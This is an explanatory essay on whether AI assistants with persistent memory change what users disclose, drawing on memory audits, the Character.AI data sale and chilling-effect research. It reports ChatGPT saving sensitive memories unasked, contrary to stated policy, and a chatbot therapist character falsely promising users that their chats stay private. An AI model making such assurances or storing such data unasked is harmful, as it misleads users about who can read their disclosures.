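# Do AI assistants with persistent memory change how people behave?

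## What assistants remember and why it might change behaviour

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The first widely used versions began every conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Most current ones have persistent memory, which means they keep information about a user after a conversation ends and use it in later ones. Several of the companies that make them also train models on conversations, using what people typed to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes.

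Both practices raise an old question from the study of surveillance, which is whether people behave differently when they believe that someone is watching, recording or learning from them. Sometimes they do, and this change is called an observation effect. If users of remembering assistants hold back, try to make a good impression or try to teach the system, the companies' records will misrepresent what those users want, and models that learn from the records may pick up the same errors.

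A man in his fifties who has felt short of breath on the stairs for a month could spend ten seconds asking the assistant he already uses for work email and recipes. But the assistant stores what he tells it, and he may wonder whether his breathing will come up next week in an answer about hiking boots, or whether his employer can read the chat. He could ask about himself anyway, which is the only option that would leave the assistant with an accurate record of him. He could also ask on behalf of an invented friend, ask generally what causes breathlessness in middle age, open a temporary chat that leaves no memory, use a search engine, or drop the matter.

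How long that record would last depends on the product. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says Claude keeps health out of its memory unless the user turns on a setting. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says Gemini may use sensitive information from a person's chats to personalise its answers whenever memory is on. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* acknowledges that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it. Microsoft advised users of an older Copilot app not to share any data they would not want the app to use, including their health status. The man on the stairs has probably read none of this. He acts on a guess about what the assistant keeps, and he may overestimate or underestimate it.

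### Four things that go by the name of memory

Saved facts are short notes about a user, such as that he is vegetarian, that he lives near San Francisco or that his manager likes brief updates. OpenAI introduced such notes in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, its June 2026 post on how ChatGPT's memory developed. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude writes them during the conversation and files them under topics, which the user can open, correct or delete.

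Claude uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches past chats for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the new question. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also used a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which draws on many chats at once and condenses them into a running picture of the user. The June 2026 release made a stronger version of this process the basis of ChatGPT's memory. Dreaming makes the distinction between a note and a retrieved chat less clear. It also makes the contents of memory harder to check, because the summary users can open is high-level and, according to OpenAI, may omit details.

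Tools that record screen or computer activity collect things the user never typed to an assistant. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* describes a Windows feature that periodically saves pictures of the screen so that the user can search them later. It is off until the user opts in, the pictures stay on the device, and Microsoft says it cannot view them. The Decoder reported on a similar opt-in preview from OpenAI called Chronicle, which turns screen recordings into written memories for Codex, the company's coding assistant.

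Training on conversations changes the model that everyone uses, whereas the other three affect the information one assistant has about one person. That person can usually delete the entry, but no user can remove a personal detail from the model's weights. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each have a training setting separate from the memory setting, as did the Copilot app that Microsoft replaced in August 2026.

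The table shows the first three for the main products in 2026. The Copilot row also draws on Microsoft's consumer privacy page for the new app and on its information for users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work.

| Product | Saved facts | Past chats | Screen or computer activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, with or without a request | Yes, condensed in the background | Chronicle, an opt-in preview in the Codex app |
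| Claude | Yes, by topic; sensitive subjects off by default | Yes, by search, on paid plans | Tasks that run in the cloud in Cowork, Anthropic's agent, feed the same memory |
| Gemini | Yes, with an editable summary | Yes, if the user has memory on | Screenshots while Gemini operates Android apps for the user |
| Copilot | Yes | The work version draws inferences from them; the consumer app keeps a history | Recall, a separate opt-in Windows feature |

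Most people leave settings alone, so defaults matter. Memory is on by default in Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans and in Microsoft Copilot. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a conversation can leave behind the memory the assistant made from it, so someone who regrets a question would have to find and delete both.

### An audit of 2,050 memories

The best evidence of what an assistant has actually recorded about people comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited regular ChatGPT users through the survey platform Prolific. These users obtained copies of their own data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and donated them to the study. The researchers analysed data from 80 people, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. They searched the logs for calls to the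 internal tool ChatGPT uses to update its memory, and traced each update to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memory entries across 1,058 conversations, involving 65 of the 80 people.

Only 84 of those entries, about 4%, followed a request to remember something. ChatGPT created the other 96% unasked, which seems inconsistent with OpenAI's later statement that saved memories depend on strong cues such as an instruction. The researchers detected requests by searching for words like "remember", "store" and "note that", so they may have missed requests in languages other than English. More than 60% of the participants lived in Europe, and some will have written in those languages. The true share of requests may be a little higher, but it would have to be far higher to change the conclusion that users rarely decide what ChatGPT saves.

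About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% fell into the law's special categories, such as health, religion and ethnicity. Among participants, 54% had something from a special category in memory, and 35% had health information. OpenAI said in its documentation at the time that ChatGPT was trained not to store sensitive details proactively. The percentages are approximate because a language model, GPT-4o, labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. Read literally, the GDPR's definition would also cover nearly every note attached to an identifiable person's account, so the 28% is better understood as the share of entries with an obvious identifier or attribute in the text.

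Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of entries. Much of it was less intimate than it sounds, because the scheme they used counts any preference or goal as a "desire", and desires made up 73% of this group. But the group also includes a note that a user had felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user relied on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short.

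The researchers also report that 84% of memories are grounded in what users had said, based on the overlap in wording between a memory and the user's whole history, including earlier memories. The figure falls to 47% when a memory is compared only with the message that triggered it. In a second test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. This is probably true, but the user might have been asking on someone else's behalf.

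A memory can therefore accurately record what a user typed and still be wrong about the user. If the man on the stairs invents a friend with breathing trouble, a faithful assistant will record the friend. Dash and colleagues built a tool that makes this sort of edit automatically. It warns users when a question would reveal something sensitive and proposes a rewording, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the reworded questions no longer tied the sensitive fact to the person asking. Their meaning also changed, with scores of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means the same meaning. A cautious user who edits by hand also leaves out some of this information.

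### Who might see the record

What people fear from a stored record depends on who they think will read it. The assistant can bring up an old remark at an awkward moment, perhaps while a colleague is looking at the same screen. The company that runs the assistant may also have access. Google has human reviewers read some Gemini chats, and removes the user's account details before outside contractors see them. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history. Google does not train on temporary chats, but it keeps them for 72 hours and may use them, with human help, to protect its users and the public. If a Copilot user allows personalised advertising, Microsoft may use their chat history and saved memories to choose the ads.

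For anyone with a work account, the employer's access is the more pressing concern, because a chat hidden from the employee's own history may still be available to the employer. Claude's "incognito" chats don't appear in the user's history, but on Team and Enterprise plans Anthropic includes them in the data exports available to the organisation's owners. Microsoft warns that an IT administrator may be able to access temporary chats in the work version of Copilot for as long as the organisation's retention policy keeps them. It also tells administrators that Copilot's work memories are stored in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox, under the same compliance rules as the rest of the mail.

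Courts and governments can get at records as well; Google lists enforceable government requests among its legal grounds for processing Gemini data.

Of all the people who might read their chats, users are least likely to think of someone who later buys the data. Character.AI, which ran a service where people talked with artificial characters that played friends, therapists and lovers, entered bankruptcy proceedings in October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. Many of its users were minors. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that the opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI picked it, and that the judge made the company reveal that an investment firm named Octave Advisors was behind the bidder. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale, claiming that the data included the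 chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors.

The attorneys general also argued that Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quoted a line from the states' filing that a character presented as a therapist produced when consumer groups tested it: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

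On 2 December the company's team announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform, including the AI models, with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gave the cash portion of the price and noted that a court hearing was still to come that month. The team wrote that user data would move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of people under 18, so someone who had hesitated years earlier over who might one day hold his chats would have had good reason to.

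### Why people might change what they say

The most familiar explanation is fear of consequences. A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful behaviour because they fear punishment or disapproval if someone has a record of it. In the simplest version, a person weighs the benefit of asking against the chance that the record will lead to a lost job, a lost insurance policy or trouble with the authorities. If this explanation is right, behaviour should change most on topics where a record could do damage, such as drugs, immigration or looking for a new employer. The change should also be larger when people imagine a more powerful reader. They should be more guarded on an account their employer pays for than on their own, and less guarded when they are given a believable promise of deletion.

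Jonathon Penney's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) argues that fear of legal or other harm does not fully explain chilling effects. It treats them as a form of social conformity: people who feel watched, and are unsure how others will take what they do, move towards what they believe others consider normal, even when they face no penalty. The theory therefore predicts caution even about subjects that are only embarrassing or unusual. It also predicts that users will not just drop some questions, as they would from fear of harm, but make their remaining questions more conventional, so that their records resemble one another more than the users do. Penney's account also implies that a hint about what most people do could change behaviour even if the risk of punishment stayed the same.

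Self-presentation is the effort to control the impression one makes. It overlaps with conformity, but people may want to seem clever or original instead of normal. It should lead people to add information as well as omit it. The breathless man might report more exercise than he takes, or phrase his question to sound medically informed. The effect should depend on whether he feels that the assistant is forming an opinion of him, and it could extend to topics as harmless as his taste in films.

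In deliberate teaching, a person changes his choices so that a system learning from them picks up a lesson he intends. He might skip a song he likes because he does not want twenty more of the same, or give an answer a thumbs-down to discourage its tone, though the content was fine. This behaviour should increase with the belief that the system learns and with the number of future encounters in which the lesson would be useful. It should disappear in a single session from which the system retains nothing. Because deliberate teaching does not depend on embarrassment, it would, unlike the other three, continue even under a perfect guarantee that no human will ever see the record.

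Whether users are teaching an assistant or staying silent matters to anyone who wants to use the data. Users who are teaching an assistant exaggerate to be understood. A system that allowed for this could learn faster from them than from people behaving naturally, but it would get no such advantage from users who stay silent.

### Why they might carry on as before

Several other factors encourage people to disclose more, and some of them, such as rapport, come from memory itself. People tend to tell more to a listener who recalls what they said last time, and an assistant with memory resembles such a listener. If rapport has the strongest effect, disclosure should deepen over weeks of use, and people with memory switched on should reveal more than people without it. Every fear-based account predicts the opposite. The conversations on Character.AI fit the rapport pattern, though they come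 from people who chose a service built for companionship.

Usefulness is a less emotional reason to share information with an assistant. To use Anthropic's example, a person with a gluten allergy gets better recipes if he lets Claude remember it. If usefulness is the motive, we would expect people to share what saves them from repeating themselves and keep back what wouldn't improve the assistant's answers. They might mention a long-term illness but not a one-off health scare.

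Habituation means that a response fades with repetition. A new memory notice, or a headline about a data sale, may make people careful for a week before they return to their old habits. If so, a twenty-minute experiment will overstate the effect of an assistant that someone has used for two years, and data spanning months should show behaviour change and then return to normal.

Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who study media and privacy, described "digital resignation" in 2019 as the condition of people who want control over their data but feel unable to get it. Resignation predicts that people will report high concern in a survey but change nothing about what they type, which makes a finding of no change hard to interpret. A man who asks an assistant plainly about his breathlessness may trust the company, may have forgotten that the memory exists, or may assume that someone already has all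 his information. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if they also ask people what they believe or follow them over time.

These forces can act on the same person at once. The average effect might be zero even though some users share more and others share less, and a dataset containing both groups would be distorted in two directions.

### From one person's belief to everyone's model

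A change in what people type would matter to them even if nobody reused the record, since a man who never asks about his breathing goes without an answer. It also matters to other people because of preference learning, which means training a model to act on preferences inferred from data about what people choose. This preference data includes ratings, comparisons between answers and records of use. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, an older post about plans to train on Copilot data, gives thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections as an example.

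In a common version of the method, a model first writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict such picks. It gives each answer a numerical score, *r*, and the gap between two scores stands for how likely people are to prefer one to the other:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

When the scores are equal, the predicted chance that A is chosen is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. In the last stage, the original model produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

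The reward model receives a user's choice but not the reason for it. A thumbs-up on a stern answer about diet might mean that the answer helped, that the user wanted to look like someone who takes advice, or that he hoped to get more answers in that style. All three are recorded as the same click. People who stayed away contribute no clicks. If the people or conversations missing from the dataset differ from those in it, the dataset has selection bias.

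For memory or training to mislead a model in this way, four things have to happen in order.

1. A person believes that someone or something is observing him. The belief may be mistaken, as when an employee trusts an incognito chat that his organisation can export.
2. He behaves differently because of it. Resignation or habit can stop the process here.
3. The record changes. If he moves to a temporary chat or a search engine, the assistant's record loses his question altogether. If he stays and edits himself, it gains a misleading one.
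4. A model that uses the record changes.

The last step can happen in two ways. An assistant can rely on a false record that a man exercises daily and give him worse advice about his breathing. A company can also train its models on many people's conversations, which spreads the distortion to users who never hid anything. This second route can fail even if the first three steps hold. For instance, OpenAI does not by default train its models on content from business accounts, so an employee who censors himself because his boss might read the chat will usually worsen only the help he gets himself.

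## Natural experiments: what people searched for and read after surveillance became public

On 6 June 2013 the journalist Glenn Greenwald began publishing classified documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked. They described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from Microsoft, Google, Yahoo and other internet companies. The surveillance was already years old, so the news changed only what people believed about who might be watching them. That made the news a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes one thing and lets them observe what follows.

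Researchers often analyse such an event with an interrupted time series. They take a regular count, fit a line to the months before the event, and measure how far the later months depart from it. Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), used the standard form to study Wikipedia, six years before he set out his conformity theory:

*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁ · *time* + β₂ · *after* + β₃ · *months since* + error

*Y*ₜ is the number of page views in month *t*, β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly growth before the event. β₂ is the sudden jump or drop when the event happens, and β₃ is any change in monthly growth afterwards. If a scare wears off, β₂ is negative and β₃ is positive, because views climb back towards the earlier trend. This is better than comparing average views before and after the event, which would make a decline already under way look like an effect of the news. But it assumes that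 the earlier trend would have continued without the event, which nobody can check directly.

### Forty-eight Wikipedia articles

Penney took the terrorism keywords from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, and matched them to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and eco-terrorism. The articles drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He also asked 415 online workers how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Penney reads this as a sign that people would avoid the topics, though the average is below the midpoint of the scale.

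Views fell at once by about 995,000 a month, more than 30% of the May 2013 figure. Part of that drop came from a single article, the page on Hamas. Its readership surged during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014, reaching 1.22 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. When Penney excluded the page, the immediate drop was just under 25%, and the trend reversed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. With the page included, the change in trend was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a lasting chilling effect depends on excluding it. Penney had a good reason to do so, but the surge also suggests that a big enough news story can outweigh any caution people feel.

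Traffic to the whole English Wikipedia fell by 15% in the same month. Penney subtracts this and concludes that about 10 percentage points of the drop remain, which is a more sensible figure to use than the 30%.

The result also depends on which articles are used for comparison. In his final analysis, Penney kept the 30 terrorism articles that raters found most sensitive, whose views fell by 26%, and compared them with articles that should not have worried anyone. Views of infrastructure articles, such as "Bridge", fell by only 2%. Articles about domestic security agencies are a closer match, and their views fell by 19% in one version of the analysis and 7% in another, which corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. Neither fall was statistically significant. But Penney tested each group separately, and finding a significant fall in one group but not in another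 doesn't establish that the two differ. Views of the terrorism articles probably did fall more, but it is hard to say by how much.

News from before June could have made the drop look larger. If the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 led more people to read about terrorism that spring, it raised the baseline Penney used to measure the drop.

The long-term decline is harder to believe. Extended to August 2014, Penney's earlier trend line gives about 3.5 million views that month for the terrorism articles, excluding the Hamas article, while his later line gives about 1.9 million. Fear could explain this gap only if it kept growing for more than a year. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised Penney's care but pointed out that his article counts covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers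 were moving to phones. His total for the whole English Wikipedia, which kept growing, covered all platforms. Some of the missing readers may have been reading the same articles on their phones. The comparison articles didn't show the same reversal, which counts against this explanation unless readers of the terrorism articles switched to phones faster than other readers did.

### Google searches, and the move to DuckDuckGo

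Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker looked for the same effect in Google searches. The 2017 version of their study used 523,340 observations from 41 countries and found significant falls in searches that were personally sensitive or sensitive to the government, according to a review of the field in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version of the study, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), gives the fall for each type of search term in the United States and ten of its main trading partners.

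Marthews and Tucker chose 282 search terms: some from the same government list, some that a group of young professionals thought would be embarrassing, and, for comparison, Google's top 50 searches of 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how much trouble one term might cause the person searching for it. The researchers then tested whether searches for the riskier terms fell relative to searches for the others after 6 June. Google reports search volume as an index from 0 to 100, and the average in their data was about 13.

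| Terms with an above-average risk of trouble with | All 11 countries | United States | Other ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government | −2.1 points | −3.3 points | −1.9 points |
| A friend | −0.4 points | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.5 points |

Marthews and Tucker report that searches for government-sensitive terms fell by roughly 10%. According to Penney, an earlier draft put the fall in privacy-sensitive searches at 5%. When that draft came out, some people claimed on Twitter that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called this "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change.

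Americans cut down on searches that might interest the government, as we would expect if they feared consequences. People in other countries also searched less for things they would not want a friend to know about, although nothing in the leaks suggested that their friends could see their searches. This second drop fits Penney's conformity theory better, since a general sense of being watched could make people more cautious about anything unusual.

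Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis for 2012 with a made-up event in early June and found no effect, so the fall is unlikely to be an ordinary summer dip. They also narrowed the data to five weeks on either side of the leak, and the American fall in government-sensitive searches remained. The shorter window matters because Google compiled its top searches in December 2013. Terms that became popular late in the year could have made the sensitive ones look worse over the full year, but would have had less effect by early July.

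Their check on news coverage doesn't rule out an effect of the news, which could, for instance, have drawn attention away from the subjects on the government's list. They counted stories about Snowden and the NSA in each country each week, added the count to the analysis, and concluded that the media had not driven the result. But the count was the same for every search term in a given country and week, so it couldn't explain why sensitive terms fell relative to neutral ones. Adding it left the estimates unchanged to the third decimal place, and it was dropped from the American analysis.

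Some people moved their searches to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy. In *Chilling effects and the stock market response to the Snowden revelations*, Rosso, Nasir and Farhadloo (2020) studied its weekly traffic from January 2012 to December 2015 and found a strong increase with a break in June 2013. Four years of data are better evidence of timing than a few months would be, although DuckDuckGo also got publicity from the story. Its traffic was still only 0.4% of Google's at the end of 2013, according to Marthews and Tucker.

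### Who changed, and for how long

All these studies count page views or searches, not people. A 10% fall could mean that one reader in ten stayed away, that everyone read a little less, or that casual readers lost interest while regular ones carried on. Anyone who learns preferences from the data would need to know which happened, because selection bias is worse if a particular group leaves than if everyone cuts back equally. The counts also don't establish that the people who changed their behavior had heard of PRISM.

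Other behaviour changed only slightly and briefly. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* tracked Americans' Bing searches, their use of privacy tools and other signs of interest in privacy for 30 weeks after the leak. Use of Tor, software that hides a person's location and browsing, rose by up to 10%, but only in the third to fifth weeks. Views of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose by 75% but returned to normal by the fifth week. Over the same period the media kept publishing as much about Snowden and PRISM as before, so the public seems to have lost interest well before journalists did.

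This doesn't contradict Penney, or Marthews and Tucker, because avoiding a search takes less effort than installing Tor, and a person may stay wary of a subject without reading about privacy. But it makes a permanent chilling effect less likely. The evidence from 2013 supports a modest drop, which started quickly, in reading and searching about sensitive topics. The drop could well have faded later as people got used to surveillance, but Penney's data end too soon to tell.

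### Two laws with little visible effect on expression

Researchers have also studied laws that made speaking online riskier, with weaker results. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) fines social media platforms that fail to remove hateful posts. Maaß and colleagues (2024) compared more than seven million comments on ten Facebook pages of German parties and media outlets, posted before and after the law took effect. According to Festic and colleagues' summary, the share of comments deleted from each post rose slightly over two months, but neither the number of comments nor their tone suggested self-censorship.

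Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that the same law did make social media posts less hateful. Both results can be right, because the law makes platforms remove posts, which can make posts milder on average even if no author holds back. The null result is also weak evidence about private questions, because people who argue under a political party's Facebook post already expect strangers to read them, and the platform, not the commenter, risked a fine.

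Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 Hong Kong residents in two waves about the national security law that China imposed in 2020. They found no direct chilling effect on political expression on Facebook, again according to Festic and colleagues' summary, although one would expect a larger effect from a law that threatened individuals. People who opposed the government were more afraid of the law. Their fear led them to manage their privacy more carefully, which was associated with more political engagement.

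Someone who is afraid of the law may not describe his politics honestly in a survey. But Mak and colleagues asked the same people about both their fears and their behaviour, whereas page counts record only behaviour. Their finding suggests that good privacy controls can keep frightened people talking, and an assistant's temporary chat might do the same for a user who trusts it.

### From state surveillance to an assistant's memory

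The surveillance Snowden revealed in 2013 had been hidden by governments and gave the people being watched no direct benefit. Companies advertise their assistants' memory, and users benefit from it, so we should expect less avoidance than in 2013 on topics where memory helps.

There is also reason to expect a larger effect from assistants with memory than from mass surveillance. In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker argue that mass digital surveillance has a chilling effect, despite the common view that it affects people less than the older kind does. On that view, a driver may panic at the sight of a police car but ignore a programme that collects everyone's data, because the car suggests that the police are interested in him in particular. An assistant that mentions a user's breathlessness in an answer about hiking boots is more like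 the police car, because it shows him that the record is about him.

People seem to pay attention to privacy changes in ordinary products, not only to government surveillance. In the Bing data, searches for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the week after the PRISM story. Later that year, they rose by 0.03 and 0.05 points in two separate weeks when the media reported that Facebook had removed a privacy setting and that Google had removed privacy features from Gmail and Android. The study didn't show that those reports caused the increases, and people who look up privacy don't necessarily change what they type.

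An interrupted time series also needs data from before the change, and many assistant users have none. Someone who opened their first account with memory already on may have been careful from the first message, in which case their record would show no drop.

The closest chatbot equivalent to the Snowden revelations came in May 2025, when a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order was part of The New York Times's copyright case against the company. OpenAI said it did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu accounts, and the company's duty to keep new chats ended that September. Researchers therefore had a start date, an end date and a comparison group, although people with Enterprise or Edu accounts may already have been guarded because of their employer or university.

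No one appears to have published a study of how people used ChatGPT before and after the order, or of chatbot use around any similar privacy event. Wikipedia and Google publish figures on what people read and search for, but outsiders have no weekly count of how many people ask ChatGPT about a given illness. Donated chat histories, like those Dash and colleagues collected for their audit of ChatGPT's memories, could partly fill the gap. The chats are dated, so researchers could compare each person's use before and after the order. But users who reacted to the order by deleting their chats or closing their accounts would have little or nothing to donate.

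## Randomised experiments: reminding people that their data are collected

Other news could explain part of the drop in searching and reading that followed the Snowden leaks, because researchers didn't control who heard about them. In a randomised experiment, researchers remind a randomly chosen group that companies or governments collect their data, show everyone else something similar without the reminder, and compare what the two groups do next. With enough people, a clear difference between the groups must come from what the researchers showed them. These experiments are less realistic, though, because most record what people say they would do, a few minutes after the reminder, in a study they have agreed to join.

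### Nineteen news stories in six weeks

Festic and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment so far, in Switzerland in September and October 2023. They recruited a sample that matched German-speaking Swiss internet users in age, gender and education, and told participants the study was about online news. Over six weeks, each participant received 19 prompts on a phone or computer. Each prompt began with a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps, and ended with questions. The analysis covers the 827 people who completed at least 12 prompts.

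At every prompt, each person had a 70% chance of getting an article about dataveillance, the automated, continuous collection, storage and analysis of people's digital traces. Otherwise they got an article on the same topic that left surveillance out. For example, one ordinary article covered a new abortion ban in some US states, while the dataveillance version described women deleting their period-tracking apps for fear of how someone might use the data under the ban. Nearly everyone received both kinds of article over the six weeks, so the researchers could compare the same person's responses to each kind. This kept differences in how guarded people naturally are out of the comparison.

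| Behaviour | What people did | Change after a surveillance article | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion | Rated their comfort from 1 to 5 | −0.17 points | −0.21 to −0.13 |
| Searching | Said whether they felt comfortable searching and, if so, pasted a link they had found | Odds ratio 0.87 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Disclosing | Answered a personal question or said they weren't comfortable answering online | Odds ratio 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.93 |

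The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 0.87 means the odds fell by 13%. If someone had a 60% chance of searching after an ordinary article, the chance would be about 57% after one about surveillance. An odds ratio of 0.77 would lower a 90% chance of answering a question like "Were you vaccinated against COVID?" to about 87%.

These changes are small, and the largest set of answers is about how comfortable people felt rather than what they did, since nobody in the study posted an opinion. The search and disclosure measures are better because people had to find a link or give an answer, but they still depend on what people will do for a university research team.

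The articles also barely changed how closely watched people felt. The researchers measured this at each prompt with statements such as "My every move is watched online", again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.77 after surveillance articles and 3.69 after ordinary ones, and the researchers estimated the difference at only 0.04 using a statistical model. Comfort with sharing opinions fell about four times as much as the feeling of being watched rose, although that feeling was expected to cause the fall.

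The scale may have missed part of the change. The paired articles also differed in more than surveillance. A reader may have strong views about an abortion ban but none about deleting an app, and so have less to share about the app. The article about the apps also told readers what other women had done, and under Penney's conformity theory that alone could make a reader careful. The design can't separate these explanations from the effect of surveillance.

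Festic and colleagues left out two topics, cyber grooming and household electricity use, because articles about them didn't increase the feeling of surveillance. That makes sense in a test of what the feeling does, but it means the results slightly overstate the effect of surveillance stories in general.

The researchers estimate that the effect on comfort with sharing opinions varied between people, plausibly from −0.50 to +0.17, so a few became more willing to speak. They suggest that this greater willingness could be reactance, the urge to reassert a freedom that seems under threat. They found no consistent evidence that age, gender or education made people more susceptible, although some of their models for searching and disclosing failed to produce usable estimates. Whichever article they read, women were 0.36 points less comfortable than men with sharing opinions, twice the effect of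 a surveillance article.

The following spring, the researchers invited 33 participants to focus groups and showed them their own results. Most recognised themselves in them. Those who didn't said they held back more in everyday life than in the study, because they trusted the university. The experiment may therefore understate the effect, but by then the participants knew what the researchers had been looking for.

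### Whether the reminders add up

A drop of 0.17 points would matter much more if it built up over time. The theory behind the Swiss experiment predicts that it will, because each reminder lowers people's willingness to communicate and the next one arrives before they have fully recovered. Festic and colleagues tested this by checking whether people who happened to receive more surveillance articles were less comfortable on average over the whole study.

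Suppose that nothing builds up, and an article affects only the answers that immediately follow it. Then a person's average comfort with sharing opinions should be

*average comfort* = *baseline* − 0.17 · *s*

where *s* is the share of that person's prompts that contained a surveillance article. If the effects accumulate, the slope should be steeper than −0.17. The researchers estimated a slope of −0.42, with a 95% interval from about −0.93 to +0.09. That range includes no effect, a purely momentary effect and a large cumulative one. The result isn't statistically significant, but it tells us almost nothing about accumulation.

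This is because the 70% chance gave most people about 13 surveillance articles out of 19, and few people got many more or many fewer. Comparing someone who got 11 with someone who got 15 is a poor test of what constant exposure does. The researchers thought it infeasible to include a separate group that received only ordinary articles.

Greater exposure was associated with lower comfort with searching, and the slope of −0.19 is much steeper than a momentary effect of about three percentage points would produce. But this was one of three tests, and its p-value was 0.03, so the result could easily be chance. The slope for disclosing was close to zero. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether chilling effects accumulate.

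The trends over the six weeks are also hard to interpret. Comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points between the first prompt and the last, which is more than a surveillance article reduced it. Comfort with disclosing personal information fell. In a preliminary analysis of the same data, *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance*, Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues (2024) interpret the fall as accumulation and suggest that the rise may partly reflect recovery between reminders. Because the theory can explain both a rise and a fall, these trends do little to test it. People may also have grown used to the questions or come to trust the researchers more.

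Odermatt and colleagues also found that participants' sense of surveillance rose from 3.53 at the first prompt to 3.80 at the last. Yet participants also became more comfortable giving their opinions, which looks more like resignation than fear. If something similar happens with assistants, users who become more aware of what the memory holds won't necessarily say less.

### A reminder and a promise in Kazakhstan

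Switzerland is a democracy with strong data protection, where few people expect trouble for reading about a health app. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) tested a reminder in Kazakhstan, where online surveillance posed a real danger. Mass protests there in January 2022 ended in fighting, thousands of arrests and hundreds of deaths. The government monitors social media, and in 2019 it pushed people to install a certificate that could decrypt their internet traffic.

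A total of 5,025 people completed Karpa's online survey in November 2023. Karpa randomly assigned them to first read ordinary instructions, a reminder that the government might have access to information about their online activity, or an assurance that encryption kept their answers confidential. Karpa then asked them whether four things were justified: taking part in protests for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and working more than 50 hours a week. The question about working hours was a check, because nobody should fear answering it. Karpa counted how often people chose "prefer not to answer".

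The surveillance reminder increased refusals on the three political questions by an average of 3.3 percentage points, from a starting level of about 30%. It had no effect on the question about working hours. Much of the increase came from the protest question, where refusals rose by about 4 points. The increase for sanctions was not statistically significant, and the increase for the invasion was only marginal. We would expect this pattern if people judged the risk of each question separately, since protest was the subject over which the Kazakh state had most recently used force.

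Refusals rose by 6.1 points among people who followed at least some foreign media, compared with 0.9 points among those who used only domestic sources. Karpa attributes this to better-informed people knowing which subjects are dangerous. But people who followed foreign media also started out about 12 points less likely to refuse, so they had more room to become cautious, and many of the others may already have been silent. Higher education made no significant difference, which is some evidence against Karpa's explanation.

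The refusals also changed the balance of the remaining answers. After the reminder, the share of people saying the invasion was "not justified" fell by 4.2 points, while the share saying "justified" rose by 0.9. Among people who gave an opinion, support for the invasion therefore rose from about 37% to about 40%. Some of that shift could be chance, but it illustrates how a small number of refusals can bias a dataset if they come mostly from one side.

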